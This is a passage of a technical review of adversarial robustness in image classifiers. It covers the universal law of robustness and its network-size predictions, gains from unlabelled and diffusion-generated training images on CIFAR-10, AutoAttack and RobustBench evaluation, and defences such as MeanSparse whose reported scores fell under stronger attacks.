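Step 1 relies on isoperimetry, a property of Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on spheres, among others. The theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions, which could represent several kinds of image. Nobody has shown that photographs satisfy isoperimetry. The theorem requires that the weights not be astronomically large. It measures distance by the ℓ2 norm, while most robustness tests use ℓ∞.

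The lower bound also requires some noise in the labels, because without it a small, smooth network might predict every label correctly. Most CIFAR-10 labels are right, so Bubeck and Sellke propose counting the difficult part of the task as noise, roughly the errors that good ordinary classifiers still make. This resembles the hard images that networks memorize late in adversarial training, but it is an interpretation and not part of the proof.

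*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) relaxes several of these conditions by extending the law to data with weaker concentration, more varied mixtures, networks with several outputs, and examples that depend on one another. The law still requires label noise.

#### Predicted network sizes

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with earlier MNIST experiments by Mądry and colleagues, though they call the comparison highly speculative. In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from roughly 10% to 90% at about 200,000 weights and reached about 95% at 3 million. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, but the images vary in far fewer ways than 784 independent pixels would. If their effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law requires 1 to 10 million weights, which is much closer to the experimental results than the classical count of one weight per image.

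"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" estimates that a robust ImageNet classifier needs 10 to 100 billion weights, assuming that the data's effective dimension is about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values. Networks trained for robustness at the time had 100 million to 1 billion weights, so the paper suggests that robust ImageNet classifiers may not have existed simply because the networks were too small.

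This prediction depends almost entirely on the effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet. With 14 million images, that gives only 560 million weights, a size that robust networks had already reached. They warn that such estimates may not suit the law, since data packed into a small region behaves as if it had a higher dimension. The prediction can shift by a factor of 50 or more, so it can't be used to decide how large a network to build.

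### A smooth fit and robust accuracy on new images

The law concerns how closely a network fits its training data and how smooth it is everywhere, not its robust test accuracy. A smooth network can misclassify new images, and one with a steep slope far from any photograph can still resist attacks.

The law also applies only to networks that fit the noise, meaning the unpredictable part of the training labels. Bubeck and Sellke point out that early stopping may avoid the law's conclusion, and they cite Rice and colleagues' results as support. Taken literally, the law requires 154 million weights for a robust CIFAR-10 classifier only if the classifier is smooth and also memorizes this noise.

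Bubeck and Sellke left the connection to robust test error as an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take it up for squared error and ℓ2 attacks of radius ρ. Let σ² now be the noise in the labels, R the average squared error on clean training data and L the Lipschitz constant. An attack can move the output by at most Lρ, so the robust training error is at most (√R + Lρ)². The test error can't be lower than the noise, with or without an attack. Therefore:

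$$\text{robust test error} - \text{robust training error} \;\ge\; \sigma^2 - \left(\sqrt{R} + L\rho\right)^2$$

If the noise is 0.04, the clean training error is 0.01 and Lρ is 0.05, the robust training error is at most 0.0225, and the robust test error is higher by at least 0.0175. A smooth function that fits noise in its training data must therefore do worse under attack on new data than on the training data.

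This inequality doesn't explain why robustness is harder to generalize than ordinary accuracy. In the same example, the guaranteed gap is larger with no attack, at 0.03. It shrinks as the attack grows, whereas in real adversarial training, robust generalization tends to get worse at larger attack budgets, at least up to a point.

More and colleagues then derive lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant. For all functions of a given smoothness, the bound grows with the number of examples as n^{1/d}. For only those functions with a small robust error, it also depends on the attack radius. Neither bound includes the number of weights, so the bounds don't show whether a larger network generalizes more robustly. The paper includes no experiments.

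#### More data at a fixed network size

Under the law of robustness, more data makes the task harder, because doubling the number of training examples without enlarging the network raises the lower limit on its Lipschitz constant by a factor of √2. Larger datasets would then require larger networks, provided that training continues until the network fits the noise.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) makes a stronger claim under the heading "Big data hurts robust interpolation". It drops the isoperimetry assumption and obtains the same n^{1/d} bound as More and colleagues. More data hurts because, as more points fill a bounded region, neighbours with different noisy labels get closer together, and a function that fits both must change more steeply between them, however many weights the network has.

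For images this effect is tiny. With 3,072 dimensions, doubling the number of examples raises n^{1/d} by about 0.02%. Even with an effective dimension of 40, the increase is less than 2%. The result is a valid objection to the idea that more data always makes a smooth fit easier, but it is no practical reason to expect extra images to harm a robust classifier.

### Can the network represent a robust classifier?

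Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) derive lower bounds on the network size needed for robust accuracy on new images in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*. They assume that images of different classes are always more than twice the attack budget apart, so a perfectly robust classifier exists, and ask how large a network must be to compute it. Yang and co-authors had argued in 2020 that real datasets have this separation, so better training algorithms should be able to achieve robustness.

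Again, a network needs at most about N × d weights to be robust on the N training images. For new images, one constructed problem is trivial without an attack and enormously difficult with one. The first d − 1 of an image's d values place it on a grid, and each grid point is assigned an arbitrary class. The last value is slightly above 1/2 for one class and slightly below it for the other.

An ordinary classifier only needs to check whether the last value is above 1/2. An attacker can push that value across the boundary with a tiny change, so a robust classifier has to ignore it and work out the class from the position on the grid. The classes are assigned to grid points arbitrarily, so the network has to store a separate answer for almost every point.

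For images with 3,072 values, a grid with only two positions in each direction has 2^3,071 points. The theorem then requires on the order of 10^154 weights to bring robust error below a fixed constant. More training images don't reduce this requirement, because it comes from limits on what smaller networks can compute. The requirement also holds for an arbitrarily small attack budget.

The theorem shows that, in the worst case, a network of reasonable size can't be robust even when the classes are well separated and the ordinary task is easy. Natural classes are far from arbitrary, so cats and dogs may not be as badly arranged as the grid.

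Li, Jin and colleagues also consider the more realistic case where images lie on a smooth surface with only k dimensions inside the larger space. For MNIST, k may be around 10. The required network size is then exponential in k instead of d, apart from logarithmic factors, and they prove that exponential dependence on k is unavoidable in the worst case. But here the attacker may only move an image to another point on the surface, meaning another natural-looking image. Ordinary pixel attacks leave the surface, so the more favourable result doesn't cover them.

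They conjecture from these bounds that low robust test accuracy comes from the limited power of practical networks rather than from poor training algorithms. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) shows that if memorizing a training set robustly is much harder than memorizing it ordinarily, robust accuracy on new data may have a low upper bound.

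The experiments described earlier only partly support the conjecture. Widening a network without changing the training images raised its peak robust accuracy, as one would expect if size were a limit. But adding unlabelled images raised the peak of a ResNet-18 by about 6.5 points without making the network larger. So at least that network could represent a more robust classifier than the one it had learned from 50,000 images.

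## How much has extra data raised robust accuracy?

Since 2019, the largest gains in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 have come from extra images. The runs with the most images also tend to use larger networks and train for longer, so it is easy to overstate how much the images help. The fairest measure compares the same network design with and without the extra images.

### Unlabelled photographs

In 2019, several groups independently proposed training on unlabelled photographs. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) used the semi-supervised recipe described earlier, with 500,000 photographs and TRADES. An ordinary classifier, which got 96.0% of clean test images right, supplied the machine-made labels, or pseudo-labels.

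The photographs came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from image search engines. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled part of the same collection, but most of the other pictures don't fit any of its ten classes. Carmon and colleagues therefore trained a classifier with an eleventh class for "none of the ten" and kept the 50,000 pictures it most confidently assigned to each CIFAR-10 class. They first removed near-copies of the test images, which would have made the test too easy. Many of the pictures selected as frogs or deer show something else.

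A Wide ResNet with 28 layers and a width factor of 10 (WRN-28-10) trained without the photographs reached 54.1% robust accuracy with early stopping. Training with them raised robust accuracy to 62.5% and clean accuracy from 84.5% to 89.7%. Robust accuracy fell late in training without the photographs but not with them. The group measured both robust accuracies with its own PGD attack. According to RobustBench, the network trained with the photographs has 59.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The comparison also isn't perfectly controlled, because the baseline used the original TRADES settings. The settings that worked with the photographs did badly without them.

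### Why wrong labels do limited harm

The Gaussian model from the previous section gives a first answer. If a share p of the labels is wrong, the average over n images, which serves as the estimate of the typical image θ, is roughly

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde{y}_i x_i \;\approx\; (1-2p)\,\theta + \text{noise}$$

where ỹ_i is the pseudo-label of image x_i. With 20% of the labels wrong, the signal shrinks to 60% of its strength and the noise stays about the same. Noise falls with the square root of the number of images, so about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many images make up for the errors. Wrong labels therefore raise the number of images required without limiting how robust the classifier can become.

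Carmon and colleagues prove that, in this model, a robust classifier can be trained with only the few labels needed for a passable ordinary classifier, given enough unlabelled images. Up to a constant factor, it requires the same number of images as training with full labels. Irrelevant images have a similar effect to wrong labels. If only half the unlabelled images belong to one of the two classes, training a robust classifier requires about four times as many.

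SVHN has 531,000 extra labelled images, so Carmon and colleagues could compare pseudo-labels with true ones. At a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% without the extra images, 86.0% with pseudo-labels and 86.4% with the true labels. But only 1.6% of the pseudo-labels were wrong, so the comparison gives little evidence about the effect of less accurate pseudo-labels.

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, tested how wrong labels affect robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They trained the classifier that labelled the extra images on 500 to 20,000 images, so between 7% and 48% of its labels were wrong. Robust accuracy hardly changed when up to 23% of the labels were wrong. Even at 48%, it was 6.3 points higher than that of the best network trained without unlabelled images. In ordinary training, by contrast, each extra point of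 label error lowered accuracy by almost 0.8 points.

They explain this by splitting the error under attack in two, much as TRADES does. The network of Mądry and colleagues misclassifies about 13% of clean test images, and an attack changes its answer on another 41%. Reducing the second kind of error requires stable predictions around each image, and training on an image can improve stability whatever its label. If a picture of a frog is labeled "deer", training still pushes the network to give the same answer for all images close to it.

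In the comparison by Carmon and colleagues, however, 5.2 of the 8.4 points gained correspond to higher clean accuracy. The share of images that the network got right until an attack changed its answer fell only from 30.4% to 27.2%. The explanation may still be correct, because TRADES sacrifices clean accuracy for stability, and it sacrifices less when stability is easier to achieve. There is also a limit to how wrong the labels can be. In the memorization experiments, where the labels were entirely random, networks trained with TRADES became robust on their training images but learned nothing that applied to new ones.

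### Relevant and irrelevant photographs

Uesato and colleagues also trained on all of CIFAR-10 plus photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, and their gains were much smaller. With 200,000 photographs, the accuracy of a 34-layer Wide ResNet rose from 57.1% to 62.2% under a 20-step attack, but only from 52.6% to 53.4% under MultiTargeted, a stronger attack. With 500,000 photographs, accuracy under MultiTargeted fell to 49.0%, lower than with no added photographs. They attribute the drop to the larger share of pictures that don't belong to any of the ten classes.

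That can't be the full explanation, because *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) also ranked the images by a classifier's confidence and gained 1.8 points by increasing their number from 200,000 to 500,000. Network size probably contributed to the drop. Uesato and colleagues report that robust accuracy was low even on the training images when the sets were this large. With 200,000 images, a 106-layer network reached 56.3%.

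The relevance of the extra photographs does matter, though. Carmon and colleagues mixed their selected photographs with random ones from the same collection, keeping the total at 500,000. A set with 80% selected photographs worked about as well as the full selection, and one with 50% still helped noticeably. Random photographs alone gave almost no gain. Labelled images of other things also seem to be a poor substitute. RobustBench lists a WRN-28-10 pre-trained on ImageNet at 54.9% robust accuracy, almost five points below the WRN-28-10 that Carmon and colleagues trained with unlabelled photographs.

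### Images from a generator

The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew it because it contained offensive pictures. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) replaced its photographs with synthetic data from generative models trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Part of that work became a separate paper, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021), so the two aren't independent evidence.

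The best generator was DDPM, an early diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Gowal and colleagues generated a million images, labelled them with an ordinary classifier and mixed them with the originals during TRADES training. The robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10, measured with AutoAttack and MultiTargeted together, rose from 54.4% to 60.7%. That of a much larger network, WRN-70-16, rose from 57.1% to 63.6%, and to 66.1% with 100 million images and five times as many epochs.

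This is puzzling because a generator trained on CIFAR-10 has no information about cats beyond what the 50,000 images and its own design contain. One possible explanation is that the generator makes new pictures of the same kinds of things, whereas cropping, flipping or blending only produces variations on existing pictures. Gowal and colleagues checked this by using the internal features of an image recognition network to find each image's nearest neighbour. For blended images from mixup, the neighbour was a training image 90% of the time and a test image 4% of the time. Copies made by a generator would show the same bias toward training images.

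The table gives the results for a million images from each source. FID (Fréchet inception distance) measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. The remaining neighbours were other generated images.

| Source of the extra images | FID | Nearest to a training image | Nearest to a test image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 54.4% |
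| Gaussian noise fitted to each class | 117.6 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 55.4% |
| VDVAE | 26.4 | 12.0% | 12.1% | 55.5% |
| BigGAN | 13.8 | 15.0% | 14.8% | 56.0% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.6 | 28.1% | 27.2% | 58.2% |
| DDPM | 3.2 | 29.3% | 29.2% | 60.7% |

DDPM's images are as close to test images, which were not used to train it, as to training images. StyleGAN2 has the better FID, but its images are slightly closer to the training images, and Gowal and colleagues suspect that it has memorized some of them. This slight difference in distance seems too small to explain a 2.5-point difference in robust accuracy, and Gowal and colleagues warn that their distance measure is crude.

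Surprisingly, the Gaussian images appear to help even though they are only blurs in roughly the right colours. Gowal and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that if a network had unlimited capacity, the generator wouldn't have to match the real distribution. It would only need to have some chance of producing every realistic image and almost never produce adversarial examples by accident, provided that the labelling classifier is accurate. Real networks have limited capacity, and better generators help more because less of it goes to fitting unrealistic images. The evidence that the blurs help is weak, because their gain of 0.9 points is the best of several mixing proportions and the baseline varies by about 0.4 points from run to run.

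Another part of the answer is that learning to generate and label images takes less data than learning to classify them robustly. Fifty thousand images are enough to train a good generator and an ordinary classifier with 96% accuracy, which together can supply as many labelled examples as adversarial training needs. The labels don't have to be very accurate. The WRN-28-10 still reached 58.2% robust accuracy when the classifier that labelled its data was only 74.5% accurate.

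This changes how to read the theory that robustness requires more data. The generator, the labelling classifier and the adversarial training together make up one learning algorithm, and its only data are the 50,000 original images. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues limits what any algorithm can achieve with too few images, so if CIFAR-10 has such a limit, this algorithm's score shows that it must be above 66%. Adversarial training on the original images alone therefore falls short at least partly because it makes poor use of them. However, researchers spent years improving generators on CIFAR-10, so the generator's design may reflect some extra information about the dataset.

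### Better diffusion models

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) replaced DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model. With a million EDM images, a WRN-28-10 reached 63.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, 2.6 points more than with DDPM images. The rest of the recipe also differed somewhat, so varying the number of steps EDM takes to turn noise into an image is a cleaner test of the effect of image quality.

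| Steps | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.5 | 57.8% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 62.8% |
| 20 | 1.8 | 63.4% |
| 40 | 1.9 | 63.0% |

Even the poor images from five steps raise robust accuracy by more than three points compared with using no generated images. Better image quality helps a lot at first but makes little difference beyond ten steps. These images came from a version of EDM that generates an image for a requested class, which also serves as the label. A version that doesn't take a class reached only 62.5% at best, although its FID of 2.0 was better than the 2.5 in the second row. FID therefore doesn't measure something that matters for robustness, possibly how well the labels fit the images.

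#### Repetition and robust overfitting

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of quantity by training the same network for 400 epochs with different numbers of generated images. Each epoch had 50,000 images, usually 15,000 originals and 35,000 generated ones, so every run took the same amount of computation. Each run drew about 14 million generated images, counting repeats, and dividing that total by the number of distinct generated images gives the number of repeats in the table.

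| Generated images | Uses of each one | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 280 | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 100,000 | 140 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 70 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 28 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 14 | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 5 million | about 3 | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 50 million | fewer than 1 | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Robust overfitting shrinks steadily as generated images are added and is gone at 500,000. Rebuffi and colleagues found the same with 500,000 photographs. Eliminating it doesn't require a new image at every training step, since training still used each generated image 28 times.

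Generated images can also prevent robust overfitting when training still repeats the originals. In their longest run on this network, Wang and colleagues used 20 million generated images and trained for 2,400 epochs. Originals made up a fifth of each batch, so each appeared about 480 times, more often than in the 400-epoch run without generated images. Robust accuracy still ended at its peak of 67.3%, whereas it fell from 54.6% to 44.9% in the 400-epoch run. Apparently a network can train on an image hundreds of times without harm if most of each batch is generated. This is likely because a weight change that fits one image by worsening predictions around many others now raises the loss.

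The gains seem to level off after 500,000 images partly because the runs were short. A 400-epoch run can't use most of a set of 50 million images. With 20 million images, going from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised robust accuracy from 63.8% to 67.3%. Without generated images, going from 400 to 800 epochs lowered peak robust accuracy by more than a percentage point. Extra images therefore help largely by making long training useful.

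The largest network, WRN-70-16, reached 70.7% with 50 million images and 2,000 epochs. Its clean accuracy was 93.3%.

#### Datasets that are harder to generate

Extra data may help more on CIFAR-10 than on most datasets. Tiny ImageNet has small pictures from 200 of ImageNet's classes. When Wang and colleagues trained EDM on Tiny ImageNet alone, a million generated images raised robust accuracy only from 21.6% to 23.4%. With an EDM trained on all of ImageNet, robust accuracy reached 31.3%. Most of the gain from 21.6% to 31.3% therefore depended on real images from outside the training set. On ImageNet itself, Gowal and colleagues used generated images to raise robust accuracy only from 44.4% to 45.3%.

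### Data gains and algorithm gains

The next table lists the CIFAR-10 comparisons that use generated images. The network design is the same within each row, but the rows with more than a million images also involve longer training.

| Network | Original images only | Extra images | With extra images | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.6% | 100 million (DDPM) | 58.5% | 7.9 |
| WRN-28-10 | 54.4% | 1 million (DDPM) | 60.7% | 6.3 |
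| WRN-28-10 | 54.4% | 1 million (EDM) | 63.4% | 9.0 |
| WRN-28-10 | 54.6% | 20 million (EDM) | 67.3% | 12.7 |
| WRN-70-16 | 57.1% | 50 million (EDM) | 70.7% | 13.6 |

RobustBench lets us compare algorithms on the same network design, a Wide ResNet with 34 layers and a width factor of 20. The early-stopped PGD network of Rice and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 53.4%. As of April 2026, the best entry that the leaderboard marks as using no extra or synthetic images reaches 58.1%. Better algorithms have added 4.7 points since 2020. The smaller ResNet-18 scores slightly above 58.1% when it trains with generated images.

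The leaderboard omits some results, so it understates what algorithms can do. Rebuffi and colleagues reached 60.1% robust accuracy on the original images alone by combining weight averaging with CutMix, 2.9 points above the previous record without extra data. On this evidence, algorithms have added about five to seven points to early-stopped training, and generated images have added between six and fourteen.

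Gains from extra data overlap with gains from methods such as CutMix and adversarial weight perturbation, so they can't simply be added together. When Rebuffi and colleagues added CutMix to training with generated images, robust accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, from 63.6% to 64.2%. With EDM images, CutMix lowered it by half a point. Adversarial weight perturbation shows a similar pattern. On RobustBench, a WRN-28-10 trained with this method and extra data scores 60.0%, only half a point above the network of Carmon and colleagues. These methods work largely by limiting overfitting, and a large training set already reduces it.

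*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) adds a training signal that pulls a classifier's internal features towards those of a diffusion model. The paper reports consistent improvements across datasets, which suggests that training on generated images alone doesn't give the classifier everything useful that the diffusion model has learned.

### More images, same attack

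Extra images give the attack more starting points but don't change the attack itself. Training makes predictions stable in a small region around each training image, and a test image is safer if the network has learned to be stable around similar images.

Two results support this account. Random photographs hardly help, as expected if the trained regions have to be near the test images. When Wang and colleagues added generated images, robust accuracy fell on the training images but rose on the test images. The network fit each region less completely but covered more of the range of images it would be tested on.

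Further gains in robust accuracy require much more data. In the 400-epoch runs, the first 500,000 generated images added more than eight points to peak robust accuracy, and the next 49.5 million added less than two. Longer training and larger networks partly offset this, but the 2024 record of 73.7% still needed 300 million synthetic images, six times as many as Wang and colleagues used, to gain another three points.

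## How far has the best robust accuracy risen since 2017?

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose from 44.0% in 2017 to 73.7% in 2024. Both figures come from AutoAttack, which independent researchers ran in the same way on both networks. The scores researchers published for their own defences give a very different history.

### Published scores and AutoAttack scores

Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* and ran it on 49 networks from recent papers. All but one scored lower than their papers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10 points and 8 by more than 30. The exception differed from its reported figure by 0.03 points, and that figure came from a much more compute-intensive attack with 180 restarts.

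The errors also changed the ranking of the defences. Adversarial interpolation training had the highest published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the comparison, 68.7%, six points above Carmon and colleagues' network. Under AutoAttack it got 36.5%, worse than Mądry and colleagues' original 2017 network. The Carmon, Zhang (TRADES) and Mądry networks each lost only about three points, while another defence fell from 32.3% to 0.3%.

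Croce and Hein trace many of the inflated scores to ordinary PGD's fixed step size, which suits some networks and not others, and to its usual loss. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 100%, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to move in. Multiplying a network's output scores by a large constant can produce this effect without changing any of its answers. For one defence, a gradient attack with the usual loss left accuracy at 79.7%, while the same kind of attack with a better loss reduced it to 41.2%.

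### How AutoAttack works

AutoAttack runs four attacks in order, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to change:

1. Auto-PGD with the usual loss. It starts with a step of twice the budget and checks its progress at planned points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and returns to the best point so far.
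2. Auto-PGD with a loss that ignores the scale of the outputs. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer and succeeds if that change is within the budget.
4. Square Attack, which uses only the network's output scores and no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

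The loss in the second attack is a version of the difference of logits ratio. Let z_i be the network's output score for class i, y the correct class, and z_(1) and z_(3) the highest and third-highest scores. Then:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

If the correct class scores 8 and the next two score 6 and 3, the loss is −2/5, or −0.4. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 still gives −0.4, so this kind of scaling, which defeats ordinary PGD, has no effect. The loss turns positive once the network is wrong. The version in AutoAttack replaces the runner-up with the chosen target class and changes the denominator slightly.

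On the network of Mądry and colleagues, the best single attack left 44.3% robust accuracy, and using all four together lowered that only to 44.0%. The extra attacks matter much more for unusual designs such as k-winners-take-all, in which each layer keeps only its largest values. On that design, FAB failed on every image, the second attack left 32.3%, and Square Attack left 20.4%.

AutoAttack still gives only an upper limit on true robust accuracy, but we can see how close that limit is for two networks that were trained to have a provable minimum. On MNIST, Croce and Hein measured 94.0% against a proven minimum of 93.3%. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists 32.6% against a proven minimum of 32.2%. These networks may be easier to attack thoroughly than the leading ones, which have no such guarantee.

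### What RobustBench accepts, and how it changes a score

A fixed test creates its own problem, because people can design defences that happen to defeat it. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, therefore exclude three kinds of classifier from the leaderboard:

- those whose gradients with respect to the image are zero almost everywhere, for example because they round the pixel values
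- those that use randomness when they answer
- those that solve an optimization problem for each image before they answer.

Such designs often make gradient attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rule could also exclude a good defence, but they chose reliable scores over openness. They plan to relax the rule if someone finds a dependable standard test for these designs.

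A new RobustBench entry needs a public paper and a copy of the trained network. The maintainers run AutoAttack on the network themselves, and anyone may then submit a stronger attack. RobustBench ranks entries by the lowest score from any attack and lists that score beside the AutoAttack score.

AutoAttack also warns users when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient-based attacks achieved. Square Attack uses less information about the network and should not do better, so this suggests that the gradients are misleading. The k-winners network triggered the warning. Its paper had reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, but AutoAttack measured 18.5%, and running Square Attack from 30 random starts lowered it to 7.4%.

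### The CIFAR-10 record

The table lists the main steps in the record, using each entry's lowest known score. The 2020 row is the largest network in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training*, and the second 2023 row is a redesigned Wide ResNet by Peng and colleagues. The weight counts are in millions.

| Year | Entry | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Network | Weights | Extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
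| 2017 | Mądry | 44.04% | 87.14% | WRN-34-10 | 46 | none |
| 2019 | Zhang (TRADES) | 53.08% | 84.92% | WRN-34-10 | 46 | none |
| 2019 | Carmon | 59.53% | 89.69% | WRN-28-10 | 36 | 500,000 photographs |
| 2020 | *Uncovering the Limits* | 65.87% | 91.10% | WRN-70-16 | 267 | photographs |
| 2021 | Rebuffi | 66.56% | 92.23% | WRN-70-16 | 267 | photographs |
| 2023 | Wang | 70.69% | 93.25% | WRN-70-16 | 267 | 50 million synthetic |
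| 2023 | Peng | 71.07% | 93.27% | modified WRN-70-16 | 267 | 50 million synthetic |
| 2024 | Bartoldson | 73.71% | 93.68% | WRN-94-16 | 366 | 300 million synthetic |

The best robust accuracy rose by 29.7 points in seven years, or 4.2 points a year, but most of the gain came early. It rose by 7.3 points a year from 2017 to 2020 and by 2.0 points a year from 2020 to 2024. Gains in points naturally shrink as a score approaches its maximum, but progress also slowed when measured by robust error, which fell by about 15% a year in the first period and 6% a year in the second.

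The gains have different causes. TRADES gained nine points on the same network design, mostly by stopping training early, and its perturbation budget of 0.031 is slightly below 8/255. Carmon and colleagues gained another 6.5 points with a smaller network and more training images. About half of the next 6.3 points came from better training settings, which brought a WRN-28-10 in *Uncovering the Limits* to 62.8%, and the remaining 3.1 points came from a network with seven times as many weights.

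From 2021 to 2023 the network design stayed the same, and replacing photographs with a much larger set of generated images came with a gain of 4.1 points. Peng's changes to the design added only 0.4 points. The last gain is harder to divide among causes, since the network, the number of images and their quality all changed. Bartoldson and colleagues also entered a smaller network, with about 79 million weights, that scored 71.6%. It has fewer than a third as many weights as Peng's network but scored slightly higher, so a larger network can't explain all of the last gain.

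Clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy after 2019. An attack could change the answer on about 49% of the test images that the 2017 network got right, compared with about 21% for the 2024 network.

### Records that did not survive a closer look

By AutoAttack alone, the top entry would be MeanSparse, at 75.28%. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, add it to a network that has already gone through adversarial training. For each channel in each layer, they measure the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the values over the training set. Any value a that is close to the mean is then set to the mean:

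$$a_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a-\mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 0.4 and α = 0.25, every value between 0.9 and 1.1 becomes 1. The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit them.

The output is flat inside this band, so its gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues point this out, and it is why they add the step after training. But the zero gradient also hinders gradient attacks, because it doesn't show that raising a value from 1.05 to 1.12 would change the output.

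The stronger test on RobustBench uses backward pass differentiable approximation, which runs the real network forwards but computes its gradients as if the flat step were smooth. Under this test, MeanSparse's score dropped to 73.10%, below that of the network it was meant to improve. The same thing happened in the other cases, including one on the RobustBench list for CIFAR-100.

| Defence | Network it builds on | That network's score | AutoAttack | Lowest known score |
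|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | Bartoldson, 2024 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | Peng, 2023 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse (CIFAR-100) | Wang, 2023 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE | Rebuffi, 2021 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

The neural ODE defence passes the network's features through a block that solves a differential equation. A simple attack exposed it by computing adversarial examples on the original network and trying them on the modified one. Without that test, this 2021 defence would have held the record until 2024, ahead of both 2023 entries in the table above.

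Additional attacks barely lower the robust accuracy of plain adversarially trained networks. The 2020 and 2021 records each lost 0.02 points or less, and Wang's CIFAR-100 network lost 0.01 points. So AutoAttack seems reliable for the networks in the record table and much less so for defences added on top of them. An AutoAttack score can also stay in use after it has been corrected. *VanillaBench*, from July 2026, still describes MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 network and gives the 75.28% figure.

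### Has the field stalled since 2024?

Bartoldson's network still led the leaderboard in April 2026, two years after its release. The CIFAR-10 entries that *VanillaBench* counts for the ℓ∞ budget date from 2018 to 2024. Progress may have stopped, or people may have stopped submitting models.

At least one later result is higher. In a 2025 conference paper, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues report 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% robust accuracy, though their detailed results table gives 74.94% for the latter. A vision transformer cuts an image into small patches, here 2 × 2 pixels, and learns which patches to compare with one another. Their model has 302 million weights, and they trained it with TRADES on CIFAR-10 and the same 50 million synthetic images that Wang and colleagues used in 2023.

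Wu and colleagues tested the transformer only with AutoAttack, and RobustBench did not list it in April 2026. Its score is more trustworthy than MeanSparse's 75.28% because the transformer has no added step that could hide its gradients, but another attack might still lower the score.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the transformer design. A smaller transformer with 85 million weights scored 71.3% after 2,000 epochs of training, against 70.7% for Wang's WRN-70-16. That difference is about the size of the test's sampling error, although the transformer has a third of the weights. The larger transformer scored 72.2% after 2,000 epochs, and training it for 10,000 added another 2.8 points. Its 1.3-point lead over Bartoldson's network is better evidence for the design because, according to Wu and colleagues, that network also trained for 10,000 epochs, with more and better images.

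The transformer also depends heavily on generated images. With shorter training, the smaller version reached 56.9% robust accuracy under 40-step PGD using the original images alone, and 73.8% when nine tenths of the training images were generated.

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, proposes another add-on, a classifier that compares an image's features with typical features for each class, and reports that it makes leading robust networks more robust. Wang warns that standard attacks would overstate the benefit, because a tiny change to the image can make the added classifier jump from one state to another. The paper therefore also attacks several stand-in networks and combines the results with AutoAttack. This is a better test than MeanSparse had at first, but Wang designed both the test and the defence, and the history of such add-ons is a good reason to wait for someone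 else's attack.

So the leaderboard has stalled more than the field has. But a gain of 1.3 points over the 2024 record is still small, and it fits the slower pace since 2020.

### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

CIFAR-100 uses the same perturbation budget of 8/255 and has the same number of training images as CIFAR-10, but only a tenth as many per class. Its best score on RobustBench is 42.66%, from Wang's 2023 network. The best entry in 2019 scored 28.4%, so the gain was about 3.6 points a year over four years. Wu and colleagues report 44.07% for their transformer, again tested only with AutoAttack.

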